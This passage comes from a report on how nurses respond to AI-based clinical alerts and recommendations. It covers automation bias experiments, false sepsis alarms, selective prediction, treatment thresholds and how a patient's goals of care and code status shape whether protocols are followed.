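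Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, tested 59 registered nurses and nine physicians on short invented cases. Each case came with a diagnosis and recommendation written by a language model, and 11 of every 21 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted about 84% of the correct recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones. Before learning which were wrong, they also trusted the wrong ones less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. So they had some sense of which recommendations were wrong, but often accepted them anyway. The study was a small pilot that recruited from a paid online panel, participants reported their own professions, and most registered nurses do not choose diagnoses at work.

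Experience helps, but even specialists can be misled. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. None of the participants were nurses, but the results fit the wound study, in which people skilled at the specific task were harder to mislead.

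### Why most alerts for a rare condition can be false

Most alerts from Epic's second sepsis model were false, partly because so few patients have sepsis. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 patients have a dangerous condition, and a model flags 90% of the patients who have it and 10% of those who don't. It would flag 18 patients correctly and 98 incorrectly.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
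| Has the condition | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Does not have it | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 alerts, or about 16%, are correct. The model makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups, but the healthy group is 49 times larger, so false alerts outnumber correct ones. If 200 of the 1,000 patients had the condition, the same model would produce 180 true alerts and 80 false ones, and 69% of its alerts would be correct.

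In general, the share of alerts that are correct is

sensitivity × prevalence ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the model does not flag. Prevalence is how common the condition is.

Real sepsis models show the same effect. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, tested the COMPOSER model on past records from emergency departments and intensive care units at two American medical centers. At a sensitivity of 80%, its specificity was 91% to 95%, yet only 13% to 38% of its alarms were correct. In roughly half of the false alarms, the patient still had some other serious problem within 72 hours, such as needing a ventilator, or had a suspected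 infection without organ failure.

In the invented example, a nurse who dismissed every alert would be right 84% of the time but would miss all 18 sick patients the model had flagged. The share of alerts a nurse gets right is therefore a poor measure of the nurse's judgment. If the nurse instead examined each flagged patient and reached the right answer five times in six, the nurse would confirm 15 of the 18 true cases and wrongly confirm about 16 of the 98 false ones. About half of the patients the nurse escalated would have the condition, but three sick patients would be sent back to routine care, which is why patients whose alerts are dismissed still need to be checked again later.

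The calculation assumes that the alert does not influence the nurse's examination. If the alert leads the nurse to interpret ambiguous signs as sepsis, the nurse will confirm more false alerts, and the check will be less useful than the calculation suggests.

### Explanations

The oncology nurses in Nicholson and colleagues' study wanted to know the reason behind an alert. Evidence is mixed on whether such explanations help clinicians catch errors, as many developers hope they will. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites some studies in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice and others in which they increased it. Even explanations that clinicians consider poor can make them more confident in a system. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, similarly concludes that explanations do not consistently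 reduce automation bias and sometimes raise trust in wrong recommendations.

One reason may be that the usual explanation lists the readings that counted most toward the score. For the man with the chest infection, it might list a pulse of 112 and a high creatinine. Both readings are accurate, so the list looks convincing, but it leaves out the inhaler and his earlier blood tests. The list can help a nurse spot a false reading, such as a miscounted pulse, but it is much less useful when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from accurate readings.

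Some systems make the user commit to a decision before showing the AI's advice. Mastrianni and colleagues report that this can reduce acceptance of the advice whether it is right or wrong, so it may protect against bad advice but also lead users to reject some good advice. Users also tend to find such systems less useful.

### Information without a recommendation

A more radical remedy is for the software to organize the facts and leave the conclusion to the clinician. Mastrianni and colleagues tested this idea with 35 clinicians who treat injured patients. Thirty-four were physicians and one was a nurse practitioner, so no bedside nurses took part. Each participant listened to 12 simulated reports about an injured child. The reports averaged about 90 seconds, and participants had 30 more seconds to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases they had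 no AI support. In others a display collected the important findings as they came in, and in the rest the display also showed recommendations at the end. A quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and recommendations as with no support. They were 1.26 times as high with information alone, but that difference could easily be chance. The difference between the two kinds of support could also be chance, so the study did not establish that recommendations are better than information alone. Even among answers that participants settled on before any recommendation appeared, 64% were correct in the recommendation cases and 55% in the information-only cases. The recommendations can hardly explain much of that gap, which is another reason for caution.

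Wrong recommendations did little visible harm in this experiment, in contrast to the Ohio State results. The researchers had placed them only in borderline cases, which may have limited the harm. The timing probably mattered too, because most participants had already chosen an answer when the recommendation appeared. Only two switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after a wrong recommendation. One emergency physician said that a recommendation that conflicted with their own thinking was useful even if wrong, "because it forces me to stop and think."

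A nurse who receives a sepsis alert usually sees the AI's conclusion before seeing the patient. These results suggest that it would help to reverse the order where possible, for example by looking at the patient and forming an impression before opening the score. But when an alert catches a change nobody had noticed, it can't be delayed until the nurse has formed an opinion.

### Tools that stay silent when unsure

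Software could also withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong, an approach called selective prediction. Its designers have usually assumed that a clinician who gets no prediction will decide as well as one who never had the software. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption in a survey of 259 clinicians from nine US states. Most were physicians, and 66 were nurse practitioners or physician assistants. The survey was not open to bedside registered nurses.

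The participants treated written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot meet the body's needs. Each patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or none of them, and each disease had its own treatment. Participants handled the first three cases without AI. In the next six, half of them saw every AI prediction, including wrong ones. For the other half, the software replaced the wrong predictions with a message that the model "defers to you." The results below cover only the diseases for which the AI's prediction was likely to do harm.

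| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated almost all of the extra unneeded treatment but did not reduce missed treatment. When the AI deferred, clinicians missed 42 of every 100 treatments that patients needed, compared with 31 when they had no AI. In respiratory failure, missing a treatment may well be the more dangerous mistake.

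Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Alternatively, the predictions that remained on screen may have drawn attention to the other diseases. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision-support software, but by only 2 points among those who had. People may therefore be able to learn what a missing prediction means, but the experienced group also included more physicians and more older clinicians.

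A real system would probably do worse. In the experiment, the software withheld every wrong prediction because the researchers already knew the correct diagnoses. On a ward, it would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong.

COMPOSER, the sepsis model whose introduction in San Diego coincided with lower mortality, makes this kind of guess by comparing each new set of patient data with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. If the data do not resemble either closely enough, perhaps because key tests are missing, it reports "indeterminate" and gives no risk score. In Shashikumar and colleagues' tests, this happened for about 20% of the predictions on patients without sepsis and 8% of those on patients with it. At the second medical center, COMPOSER produced 78% to 86% fewer false alarms than a simpler neural network.

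Those tests used old records, so they could not show how a nurse would respond to the word "indeterminate." Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low-scoring one. Given Jabbour and colleagues' findings, the danger is that staff will treat the two alike. A better message would give the reason and a next step, such as "no white cell count in the past 24 hours; consider a blood test." Shashikumar and colleagues propose something similar, but no one yet knows whether it would prevent missed cases.

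A more accurate AI would leave nurses fewer errors to catch. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, tries to estimate how accurate it would need to be. In Tajima's simulation, the rate of clinical error equals the user's reliance on the AI multiplied by the AI's error rate. For a novice doing a complex task, the AI must be right at least 89% of the time to keep errors below 10%. The formula illustrates that high reliance is dangerous mainly when the AI is often wrong. The 89% figure should not guide a hospital's purchase, because Tajima calibrated the simulation on laypeople predicting the results of speed dates and left out the mistakes nurses make without AI.

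### Does reliance measure the right thing?

In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) criticize experiments of this kind for judging clinical AI by whether people trust it, accept its output and perform well on the same narrow task as the model. They point out that clinicians often accept part of a recommendation, and that the AI may play a different role on a ward than it did in the experiment. Its task may also be only one part of the clinician's work, and it may prove useful in unplanned ways, such as helping colleagues explain a decision to each other.

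The objection has merit for false alarms. If a wrong prediction makes a nurse too concerned about a stable patient, that counts as poor performance on the Ohio State scale. On a ward, the nurse might spend five minutes checking on the patient and find nothing wrong. Sivaraman and colleagues similarly point out that a wrong diagnosis can still prompt a useful test.

This argument is much weaker when the AI is falsely reassuring. A nurse who relaxes because of a low score may not visit the room, so the later steps that could correct the mistake never happen. The missed treatments in Jabbour and colleagues' study raise the same concern. Experiments on wards should therefore track what nurses do after they see the score, especially for patients whom the software has wrongly rated as safe.

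### What happens after months of use

Nearly all of this evidence comes from single sessions, while a ward nurse may see the same alert for years. Over that time, the nurse might trust the alerts enough to stop checking them, develop alert fatigue from repeated false alarms, or learn which alerts deserve attention. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithm assistance, in medicine and other fields, and found that only 51 addressed such changes.

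Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring several effects separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nurses make 70 correct decisions in 100 without an alert and 80 when they first receive it, but only 74 after six months of use. The immediate effect is a gain of 10, the habituation effect is a loss of 6, and the overall effect is a gain of 4. If the alert then goes offline and the nurses make only 65 correct decisions, that is 5 fewer than nurses who never had it. They call this last comparison the skilling effect. A one-day experiment would detect only the immediate gain of 10.

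The proposed remedy is a trial in which some clinicians start and stop using the software at different times, some use it throughout, and others never use it. The common alternative, switching the AI on for some of a clinician's patients and off for others, can bias the results because what the clinician learns from the patients with AI affects decisions about those without it.

Choudhury and colleagues' pilot provides limited evidence on how trust changes. The AI's first four recommendations were correct and the fifth was wrong, and 28 of the 68 participants accepted the wrong one. Over the full 21 cases, trust declined in one set of cases but stayed about level in the other, so errors did not steadily reduce it. Participants learned after every case whether the AI had been right, which ward nurses seldom do.

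## When do a patient's goals of care call for a departure?

Even when a prediction is correct, the nurse still has decisions to make. Whether to treat depends on the chance of sepsis, how much the treatment would help this patient, and what it would put them through. The last two depend partly on what the patient wants.

### The treatment threshold

In 1975 two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, published a formula for how sure a clinician should be of a diagnosis before treating it. The benefit, B, is how much better off a patient with the disease is with treatment than without it. The harm, H, is how much worse off a patient without the disease is with treatment than without it. If p is the probability of disease, treating everyone with that probability brings an average gain of p × B and an average loss of (1 − p) × H. The gain is larger when

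p > H ÷ (H + B).

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives examples of a low and a high threshold. Clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly. They want to be almost certain that a suspicious spot on the lung is cancer before starting chemotherapy.

A patient's goals change B and H, because "better off" depends on what the patient values. The table gives invented values, from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), that three patients might place on the possible outcomes when a sepsis alert fires. "Treated" means the patient gets the full sepsis bundle, and intensive care if needed.

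| | Wants every chance to live longer | Accepts treatment only if it is likely to help | Wants comfort only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has sepsis, treated | 70 | 45 | 30 |
| Has sepsis, untreated | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| No sepsis, treated | 85 | 65 | 65 |
| No sepsis, untreated | 90 | 80 | 80 |
| Benefit (B) | 50 | 5 | −10 |
| Harm (H) | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Treatment threshold | 9% | 75% | none |

If the model gives all three patients a 30% chance of sepsis, only the first should have the bundle. If further tests raise the probability to 90%, the second should have it too. The third would rather die in comfort within days than spend those days on drips and monitors, so the bundle would leave this patient worse off even if sepsis were certain.

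*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) uses data from a trial of rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. Among patients who had already had one clot, 7.1% had another without the drug and 1.3% with it, a relative reduction of about 81%. The drug also added 4.8 percentage points to the risk of bleeding. For someone who considers a bleed as bad as a clot, the drug is worth taking if the risk of another clot is above 5.9% (4.8 ÷ 0.812). Most patients consider a bleed about three-quarters as bad, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. Some would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, which lowers it to 0.3%. Two patients with the same 5% risk can therefore both be right to make opposite choices.

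People who agree on every probability can still disagree about treatment. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, imagine a short 14-year-old boy with no clear hormone deficiency. He may think a chance of 2 cm more height is worth two years of daily injections, while his physician may think the likely gain is too small to justify even rare side effects. Any software that recommends a treatment has some answer to such questions built into it. According to *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence*, most algorithms favor the treatment that maximizes life expectancy, although a patient may prefer the one that minimizes pain.

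Nurses and most physicians do not calculate thresholds at the bedside. Djulbegovic and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians rarely use the model, and *How do physicians decide to treat* notes that they often weigh benefit and harm intuitively. The model is still useful to a nurse because it separates how likely the disease is from what treating it would do for this person, two questions that an alert tends to merge.

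*Support of personalized medicine through risk-stratified treatment recommendations* describes a proposal by Quanstrum and Hayward for two thresholds of benefit. Above the upper one, physicians would recommend treatment whatever the patient's preferences, and below the lower one they would advise against it. Between the two, the decision would depend largely on the patient's preferences. This is a sensible way to write guidelines for people who want to recover, but it does not work for the third patient in the table, who does not count a longer life as a benefit if it comes with this treatment.

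The same reasoning applies to tests. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added a second threshold for when to test before deciding on treatment. A test is worth its burden only if the result could change what happens next. If a patient has declined everything a blood result might lead to, there is usually no reason to draw the blood.

### A correct alert for a patient who wants comfort

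In an invented case, a frail 88-year-old woman with advanced heart failure, who weighs 60 kg, is waiting on a medical ward to go home with hospice. She has chosen comfort-focused care, but her physician noted two days ago that she will take antibiotics by mouth because her last bladder infection was painful and left her confused. Nobody has entered the comfort care orders that would have turned off the sepsis alert. At four in the afternoon she is feverish and drowsy, her blood pressure is 84/50, and the alert goes off. The alert is correct, because she has sepsis from another bladder infection.

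The patient's nurse has a standing order for the blood tests and the first infusion of fluid. Before using it, the nurse wakes her, asks what is bothering her most, and checks that she still wants what the note describes. The nurse then calls the prescriber within minutes, because a patient who has declined most of the bundle still needs treatment for pain and fever.

| Bundle step | Does it serve her goals? | Who must be asked | What the nurse does meanwhile |
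|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate and blood cultures | Probably not | The patient, then the prescriber | Holds the blood draw and suggests a urine sample |
| 1,800 mL of fluid | No | The patient and the prescriber | Offers sips and mouth care |
| Intravenous antibiotics | No, but oral ones may | The prescriber, for a new order | Checks that she can swallow safely |
| Vasopressors and intensive care | No | The prescriber, with the patient or her surrogate | Tells the charge nurse about the limits on treatment |

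A lactate result would mainly help the team decide on more fluid or intensive care, neither of which she wants. A blood culture is easier to justify because it could show which antibiotic will work. A urine sample may show the same thing without a needle. If the prescriber still thinks a blood culture is worthwhile, the woman can decide whether to accept one needle.

The nurse has both a clinical and a goals-based reason to depart from the protocol on fluid. Under SCCM's 2026 guidelines, clinicians should consider the individual patient when choosing the initial volume. The nurse should give the prescriber both reasons, because a prescriber who hears only about the heart failure may order 500 mL instead of 1,800, which would still leave the woman with a drip she does not want.

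The antibiotics are the hardest step, because she wants part of that treatment. Hospitals normally give antibiotics for sepsis into a vein. Tablets are less dependable in someone with very low blood pressure, because the gut may absorb them poorly. She should hear plainly that tablets are less likely than intravenous drugs to save her life, and that they might prolong it if they work. The nurse cannot switch her to tablets without a new order, but can request one urgently and give the first dose as soon as the order arrives.

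If the patient is too drowsy to swallow, she could choke on a tablet, and her earlier agreement to oral antibiotics is no longer enough to decide her treatment. The prescriber would then need to ask her daughter, her appointed health care agent, whether the patient would have accepted an injection or wanted to stop antibiotics.

SCCM suggests moving patients who need intensive care to the ICU within six hours. Whether this woman needs it depends on her goals as well as her blood pressure, since a vasopressor infusion would mean close monitoring and probably another needle. The charge nurse and the rapid response team need to know her goals before the next abnormal reading prompts someone to transfer her.

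Whether to treat a fever can depend on the purpose of the treatment. SCCM suggests not using fever-reducing drugs to improve clinical outcomes, but makes an exception for relieving symptoms. Acetaminophen is therefore a reasonable choice for the woman, who is hot and aching. The nurse also gives the pain and breathlessness medicines already ordered, and calls the daughter early because the woman may die within hours or days.

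Her answer could change. When she wakes, she might say that her grandson arrives on Saturday and that she would put up with a drip to see him. Treatment would then benefit her much more, although her sepsis score would be the same, and the nurse would need to call the prescriber again.

Medicare's SEP-1 measure allows for both a patient's general goal and specific refusals. In a 2024 training session, Quality Reporting Center said that a prescriber's note of "comfort focused treatment" counts as a comfort care directive if it is written before sepsis begins or within six hours afterward. Refusals are easier to record because a nurse's own note is enough if the patient or an authorized advocate has refused a blood draw, intravenous fluid or intravenous antibiotics (Quality Reporting Center, 2019). Refusals remained a ground for exclusion in 2021 (Quality Reporting Center, 2021). So a bedside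 nurse can document a goals-based departure by recording a refusal, but a clinical departure, such as giving less fluid because of heart failure, needs a prescriber's note.

### Glucose checks, turning and bed alarms

Most goals-based departures probably concern smaller matters than sepsis. A dose calculator may prompt the nurse for another glucose reading every few hours in a patient who is expected to die within days. Each reading requires a finger prick, and the patient will not live long enough to gain the long-term benefits of tight control. For dying patients with type 2 diabetes, the American Diabetes Association's *Standards of Care* considers it reasonable to stop all glucose-lowering drugs. There is no consensus for type 1, but a little long-acting insulin may prevent a distressing complication. The nurse should ask the prescriber to stop or space out the checks and should mention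 any thirst or frequent urination, since very high glucose can also cause discomfort.

Federal quality measures have been slow to account for such patients. eCQM Issue Tracker's *CRP* (2023), an entry in a public log of questions and changes, records a plan to exclude people in comfort care or hospice from a measure of severe high blood sugar. In another entry, a user complained that a different hospital harm measure still included dying patients who had asked for treatment to stop.

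Turning a patient on a schedule is meant to prevent painful pressure injuries, so it often serves comfort. But turning can hurt someone whose cancer has spread to the bones. The usual two-hour interval is also less exact than a timed prompt makes it look. Nancy Bergstrom and colleagues randomly assigned 942 nursing home residents on high-density foam mattresses to turning every two, three or four hours, and found no significant difference in pressure injuries. The trial did not focus on dying patients, so it does not establish how often to turn them, but it suggests that a nurse can let a comfortable patient sleep a little longer. When a turn is needed, the nurse can give pain medicine beforehand or shift the patient's weight slightly with a pillow.

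A bed alarm raises a different problem, because the patient may be far from dying and simply want to walk. Staff switch on the alarm because his fall-risk score is high, and when he gets up to use the bathroom, it goes off and they tell him to lie down. The evidence that bed alarms prevent falls is weak. In a trial on 16 hospital units with more than 27,000 patients, Ronald Shorr and colleagues greatly increased the use of bed alarms without reducing falls. If the patient understands that he might fall and break a hip, and still wants to walk, the nurse can arrange regular walks with help and ask the team to revise the plan. If he is delirious and does not know where he is, his attempt to get up is not an informed choice, though he may still need the bathroom.

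### Dignity

Much of what patients object to in these examples is how the care makes them feel about themselves. Harvey Max Chochinov, a Canadian psychiatrist, has studied this more closely than almost anyone. In 2002 he and his colleagues published a model of dignity based on interviews with 50 people dying of cancer. It has three parts:

- concerns caused by the illness, such as pain and loss of independence;
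- the patient's own ways of keeping a sense of self, such as holding on to a role in the family or living in the moment;
- the effects of other people, including privacy, the tone in which staff speak, and the fear of being a burden.

In a separate study of 213 terminally ill patients, Chochinov's group found that only 16 (7.5%) considered loss of dignity a great concern. A nurse should therefore not assume that a patient who is dependent or has a urinary catheter feels a loss of dignity. The 16 patients with this concern also tended to report more distress and a greater need for help with daily tasks.

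Chochinov recommends asking patients what staff should know about them as people to care for them well. The question can bring out things a chart seldom contains. The woman with heart failure might answer that she taught school for 40 years and hates it when people discuss her as if she were not in the room. Her answer would be a reason for the nurse to call the prescriber from her bedside and include her in the conversation, but not a reason to refuse the sepsis bundle.

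Protecting a patient's dignity often means adapting a protocol rather than refusing it. A nurse can close the curtain, explain a test before reaching for the patient's arm, or wait until visitors leave. When patients say a treatment itself would be undignified, the nurse should ask what they mean. One may object to being washed by strangers but not by his wife, while another may object to being kept alive by machines at all. Chochinov's studies are good evidence of what dying patients care about, but they did not test whether asking this helps nurses make better decisions about protocols.

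### Which reasons come first

Reasons to follow a protocol and reasons to depart from it often conflict, and a nurse needs some way to rank them. Fedyk, Fairman and Romano (2022), in *A framework for assessing reasoning about controversial end-of-life clinical decisions*, propose an order. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government body, funded and published the article, but the ranking is the authors' own and not official policy. From highest priority to lowest, it runs:

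1. the informed preferences of the patient, or of the family or surrogate;
2. the standard of care;
3. safety concerns that arise in the particular case;
4. the hospital's policies and practices;
5. the clinician's personal beliefs.

They developed it from a case in which a nurse departed from an order and the patient suffered. A 65-year-old man with advanced liver cancer had a perforated bowel. When treatment without surgery failed, he moved to comfort-focused care, as he had wished. He soon became unresponsive, but he moaned, grimaced and held his limbs rigid. A physician ordered a continuous infusion of hydromorphone, a strong opioid. The evening nurse refused to start it on three consecutive nights because she feared it would hasten his death. Hourly doses from the resident did not control his pain, and he died after several days with signs of it.

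Fedyk and colleagues accept that a nurse must be able to stop an unsafe treatment. They object that this nurse gave no evidence-based reason, while the infusion matched both the patient's wishes and the standard of care. Saying "I'm not comfortable with this" should start a discussion in which the nurse explains whether the worry is about the dose, the law or a moral belief. A worry about the dose may be a real safety concern. A moral belief also deserves respect, but the hospital should find another nurse so that the patient still gets pain relief.

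One exception to the ranking is that a patient's preference does not oblige clinicians to provide a test or drug that has no plausible chance of helping. A capable adult can still refuse even a highly effective treatment. Fedyk and colleagues also acknowledge that professions may rank some reasons differently.

Adam Hart's refusal to give a dialysis patient the usual fluid is a harder case for the ranking. Fedyk and colleagues want clinicians to act on safety concerns, which they define as cases in which following the standard of care may not be the safest course. Read literally, though, the ranking puts Hart's concern below the standard, which seems to favor giving the fluid. Fedyk and colleagues intend the ranking for conflicts that the team cannot otherwise reconcile. In Hart's case, a physician found a treatment that answered his concern, so nobody had to choose between safety and the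 standard.

An AI-suggested protocol usually combines a standard of care with a hospital policy, so it ranks below a patient's informed preference on this list. The risk score is not on the list because it is evidence about the patient's condition, which helps nurses determine which standard of care applies. A high-risk flag is therefore a reason to examine the patient, but not yet to treat her.

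### When "do not resuscitate" is read as "do not treat"

A nurse can also depart from a protocol too readily. Suppose the man with the chest infection has an order not to attempt resuscitation, and his sepsis alert fires. A nurse who takes the order to mean that he is dying, or that he would want little treatment, may dismiss the alert. But he may want every treatment short of resuscitation. He would then be like the first patient in the table, who loses 50 points by going untreated if the alert is right.

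Two studies suggest that such misreadings occur. In an experiment published in 2002, Mary Catherine Beach and Sean Morrison gave physicians written cases that were identical except for a do-not-resuscitate order. The physicians were willing to start fewer other treatments for the patients with the order, although the order did not mention those treatments. Patricia Kelly and colleagues interviewed hospital nurses for a 2021 study in the *American Journal of Nursing* and found that they interpreted these orders in different ways.

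Studies of real patients also suggest that do-not-resuscitate orders influence treatment, but they are harder to interpret. *Be-SNAP*, a proposed national plan for sepsis in Belgium, cites several studies in which patients with these orders were less likely to survive than other patients, even after adjusting for disease severity and even when the order covered only resuscitation. Staff may have treated them less actively, but physicians may also write these orders for patients who are frailer in ways the records do not capture. The experiment is stronger evidence that the order itself influences decisions, though it tested what physicians said they would do.

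According to eCQM Issue Tracker's *Comfort Care include DNR*, a do-not-resuscitate order alone does not count as palliative or hospice care in a federal measure of opioid prescribing.

The word "palliative" can cause a similar mistake. Palliative care treats symptoms and helps patients talk through their choices at any stage of a serious illness. *Intensive Care in Patients with Solid Tumours*, a 2026 review, notes that patients can receive it alongside intensive care, for instance while doctors treat a reversible complication. The SEP-1 rules can nonetheless count an order for a palliative consultation as a comfort care directive. That may be convenient for scoring hospitals, but a nurse should not take the order as evidence that the patient has declined antibiotics.

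Even people who love a patient often guess the patient's wishes wrong. David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 studies in 2006 and found that surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences 68% of the time. Most of the studies used hypothetical scenarios, so the figure may differ in a real emergency. A nurse who met the patient that morning is unlikely to do better. Age is also a poor guide, because assuming that people over 80 would accept life-sustaining treatment, or that they would refuse it, will be wrong for many of them. *Be-SNAP* reports that many are reluctant to accept such treatment once they understand what it involves, but that clinicians rarely ask them about a transfer to intensive care.

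Some patients leave the nurse to guess what they want. In *Person-centred or nurse-centred*, Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) describe patients who hand over the decision by saying things like "you are the nurse, you know best". They also warn that lack of time can lead nurses to take over decisions unintentionally. In *The application of artificial intelligence in the context of person-centred care*, Schönfelder, Cleland and colleagues (2026) describe advocacy as making sure that patients get the care they need and understand their options. By that standard, a nurse who dismisses an alert because "he's had enough" is advocating for the patient only if the patient has said so.

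When nobody knows the patient's wishes and the alert looks right, it is usually safer to start treatment while someone finds out. A team can stop an antibiotic or an infusion an hour later, but it may be unable to undo the harm from an hour of untreated septic shock. This argument is weaker for a breathing tube, which is far more burdensome and often hard for families to ask doctors to remove. The nurse can look for an advance directive or a POLST form, call the surrogate, and tell the prescriber which treatments the record does and does not rule out.

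It is unclear how often nurses override AI suggestions because of a patient's goals, since the override studies described earlier were not designed to measure this. Alberta's redesigned alert lets prescribers choose "Patient is palliative/comfort care", and those responses could be counted. But someone would have to check them against what patients wanted, because a hurried prescriber could choose that option for a patient who only had a do-not-resuscitate order.

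### When patient, family and team disagree

If the patient can understand the choice and its consequences, the patient decides, even if the family objects. Sepsis makes it harder to tell whether a patient understands, because it often causes confusion that comes and goes. A patient may be able to say that she wants no more needles but be unable to compare two antibiotics. The nurse sees the patient over a whole shift and can tell the prescriber when she is most alert, so that the prescriber can discuss the choice with her then.

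Once the patient cannot decide, the surrogate's task is to report what the patient would have chosen. Families under strain often describe what they themselves can bear instead. If the daughter of the woman with heart failure says "do everything", the nurse might ask what her mother would say if she could see herself now. If a son disagrees, the daughter has the authority as the appointed health care agent, though the team should still hear him. Fedyk and colleagues' ranking does not resolve such disputes, because it places patient, family and surrogate together at the top.

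Families may also disagree because they expect a different outcome. The German *S3 guideline on sepsis* (2025) notes that relatives often have mistaken expectations about the prognosis, and that nobody can predict the result of intensive care exactly. It reports that holding meetings within 72 hours of admission to intensive care to identify advance directives and treatment goals improves communication and relatives' satisfaction. In the hydromorphone case, nobody could easily explain to the dying man's partner why he was still in pain, because she was deaf and could not read lips through the staff's masks.

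Fedyk and colleagues suggest four steps for handling disagreement within the team. The team first checks that everyone knows the care plan and that the plan rests on the patient's wishes and sound practice. It then looks for a gap in knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with opioid doses. If one person still blocks the plan, managers change who is caring for the patient, and if that fails, someone escalates the problem to higher management. The first step also protects a nurse who is right to object, since it may reveal that the plan never reflected what the patient wanted.

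These steps take time that a patient with sepsis may not have. While the others talk, the nurse can keep treating pain and breathlessness, continue any treatment everyone accepts, and ask the prescriber for a temporary decision on the rest. Most American hospitals have an ethics committee or consultant whom a nurse can usually call directly if the dispute continues.

### Time-limited trials

Some disagreements come from uncertainty about whether treatment will work, and trying it for a while may be the best way to find out. SCCM defines a time-limited trial as a joint plan to use life-sustaining treatment for a set period. The patient's response then guides the decision to continue, escalate or turn to other goals.

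For the man with the chest infection, the plan might be 48 hours of intravenous antibiotics, cautious fluid and oxygen through a mask, with no breathing tube. He, his daughter and the physician would agree beforehand on what would count as improvement, such as needing less oxygen and being awake enough to talk, and on what happens if he gets worse. This plan suits someone who would accept two hard days for a good chance of going home, but not several weeks with little prospect of recovery.

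SCCM's 2026 guidelines make no recommendation for or against formal time-limited trials in sepsis because there is too little evidence. Dong Chang and colleagues studied 209 critically ill patients with advanced illness at three public hospitals in Los Angeles, some treated before staff learned to offer these trials and some after. The median stay in intensive care fell from 8.7 to 7.4 days, and about 58% of patients died in hospital in both periods. This suggests that the approach can shorten burdensome treatment without increasing deaths, but the study did not randomly assign patients, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed.

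The trials also concern critical care, so using them on an ordinary ward is reasonable but needs testing. The nurse would chart the agreed signs, make sure the next shift knows when the trial ends, and call the prescriber sooner if the man says he has had enough. Any new sepsis alert during those 48 hours would still need a bedside check, because he might have developed a second, treatable infection, but the alert alone would not justify a breathing tube that he has declined.

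## Can the software take the patient's goals into account?

Software can take a patient's goals into account only if someone records them in a form it can read and someone else writes a rule for using them. The nurse caring for the 88-year-old woman with heart failure learned what the patient wanted by reading a physician's note and waking her to ask. The sepsis software used neither source, and nobody had entered the comfort care orders that would have turned off its alert.

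### Where the record keeps a patient's wishes

| Record | What a program can easily read | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Code status field | Whether to attempt resuscitation | Wishes about any other treatment |
| Comfort care order or order set | That a prescriber has ordered comfort-focused care | Exceptions, such as antibiotics by mouth |
| Scanned advance directive or POLST form | That a document exists | What the document says |
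| Free-text notes | Single words | Context, such as whether a later note replaced an earlier one |

Alert rules mostly rely on the code status field and comfort care orders because these have a few fixed values. Notes usually contain more information. In *Measuring Goal-Concordant Care Using Electronic Clinical Notes* (2025), clinicians who read patients' notes could confidently classify the overall aim of care for more than 95% of the periods they reviewed. But a nurse responding to an alert has no time to read months of notes. Language models might help by summarizing them. In *Large Language Models for Summarizing Advance Care Planning Information*, Ekbote, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026) apply these models to goals-of-care notes at UC San Diego. Summaries should include the date and original wording of the notes, because a summary that omits the word "not" could change a refusal into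 consent.

### Missing and outdated records

The patient's record often has no statement of goals for the software to read. Russell, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *Code Status Documentation Availability and Accuracy Among Emergency Patients with End-stage Disease*, searched the records of 85 patients in an Ontario emergency department who had conditions such as metastatic cancer, dementia or kidney failure that required dialysis. For 54 of the patients, the researchers found no code status within 15 minutes. They could read the document within a minute when the record system had it behind a single icon, but successful searches through old discharge summaries and clinic reports took more than four minutes on average.

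They also interviewed 32 of the patients or their surrogates. Twenty did not want resuscitation, and ten of those had no record of that preference. Twelve of the 32 had an advance directive, but only one had brought it to the hospital.

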